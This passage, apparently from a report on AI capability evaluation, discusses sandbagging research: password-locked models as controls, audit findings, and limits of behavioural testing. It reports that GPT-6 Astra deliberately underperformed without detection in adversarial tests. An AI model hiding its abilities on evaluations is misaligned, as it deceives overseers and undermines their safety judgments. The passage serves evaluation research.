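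Another control uses a *password-locked* model, which researchers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. If an elicitation procedure works, it should raise the locked model's score to the original model's level without using the password. METR suggests this check but does not require it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that further training recovered locked skills. It also warns that skills may be easier to elicit from locked models than from models that hold back because of their own goals or reasoning. Its ten test models were too few for statistical guarantees.

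A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case more runs would only measure the lowered score more precisely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes adversarial tests in which GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites earlier tests in which prompting alone recovered locked skills, but argues that some concealed abilities cannot show up in any behavioural test of the unchanged model. Fine-tuning can expose them because it changes the model, so a serious attempt at fine-tuning is still needed even after twenty prompts have failed.
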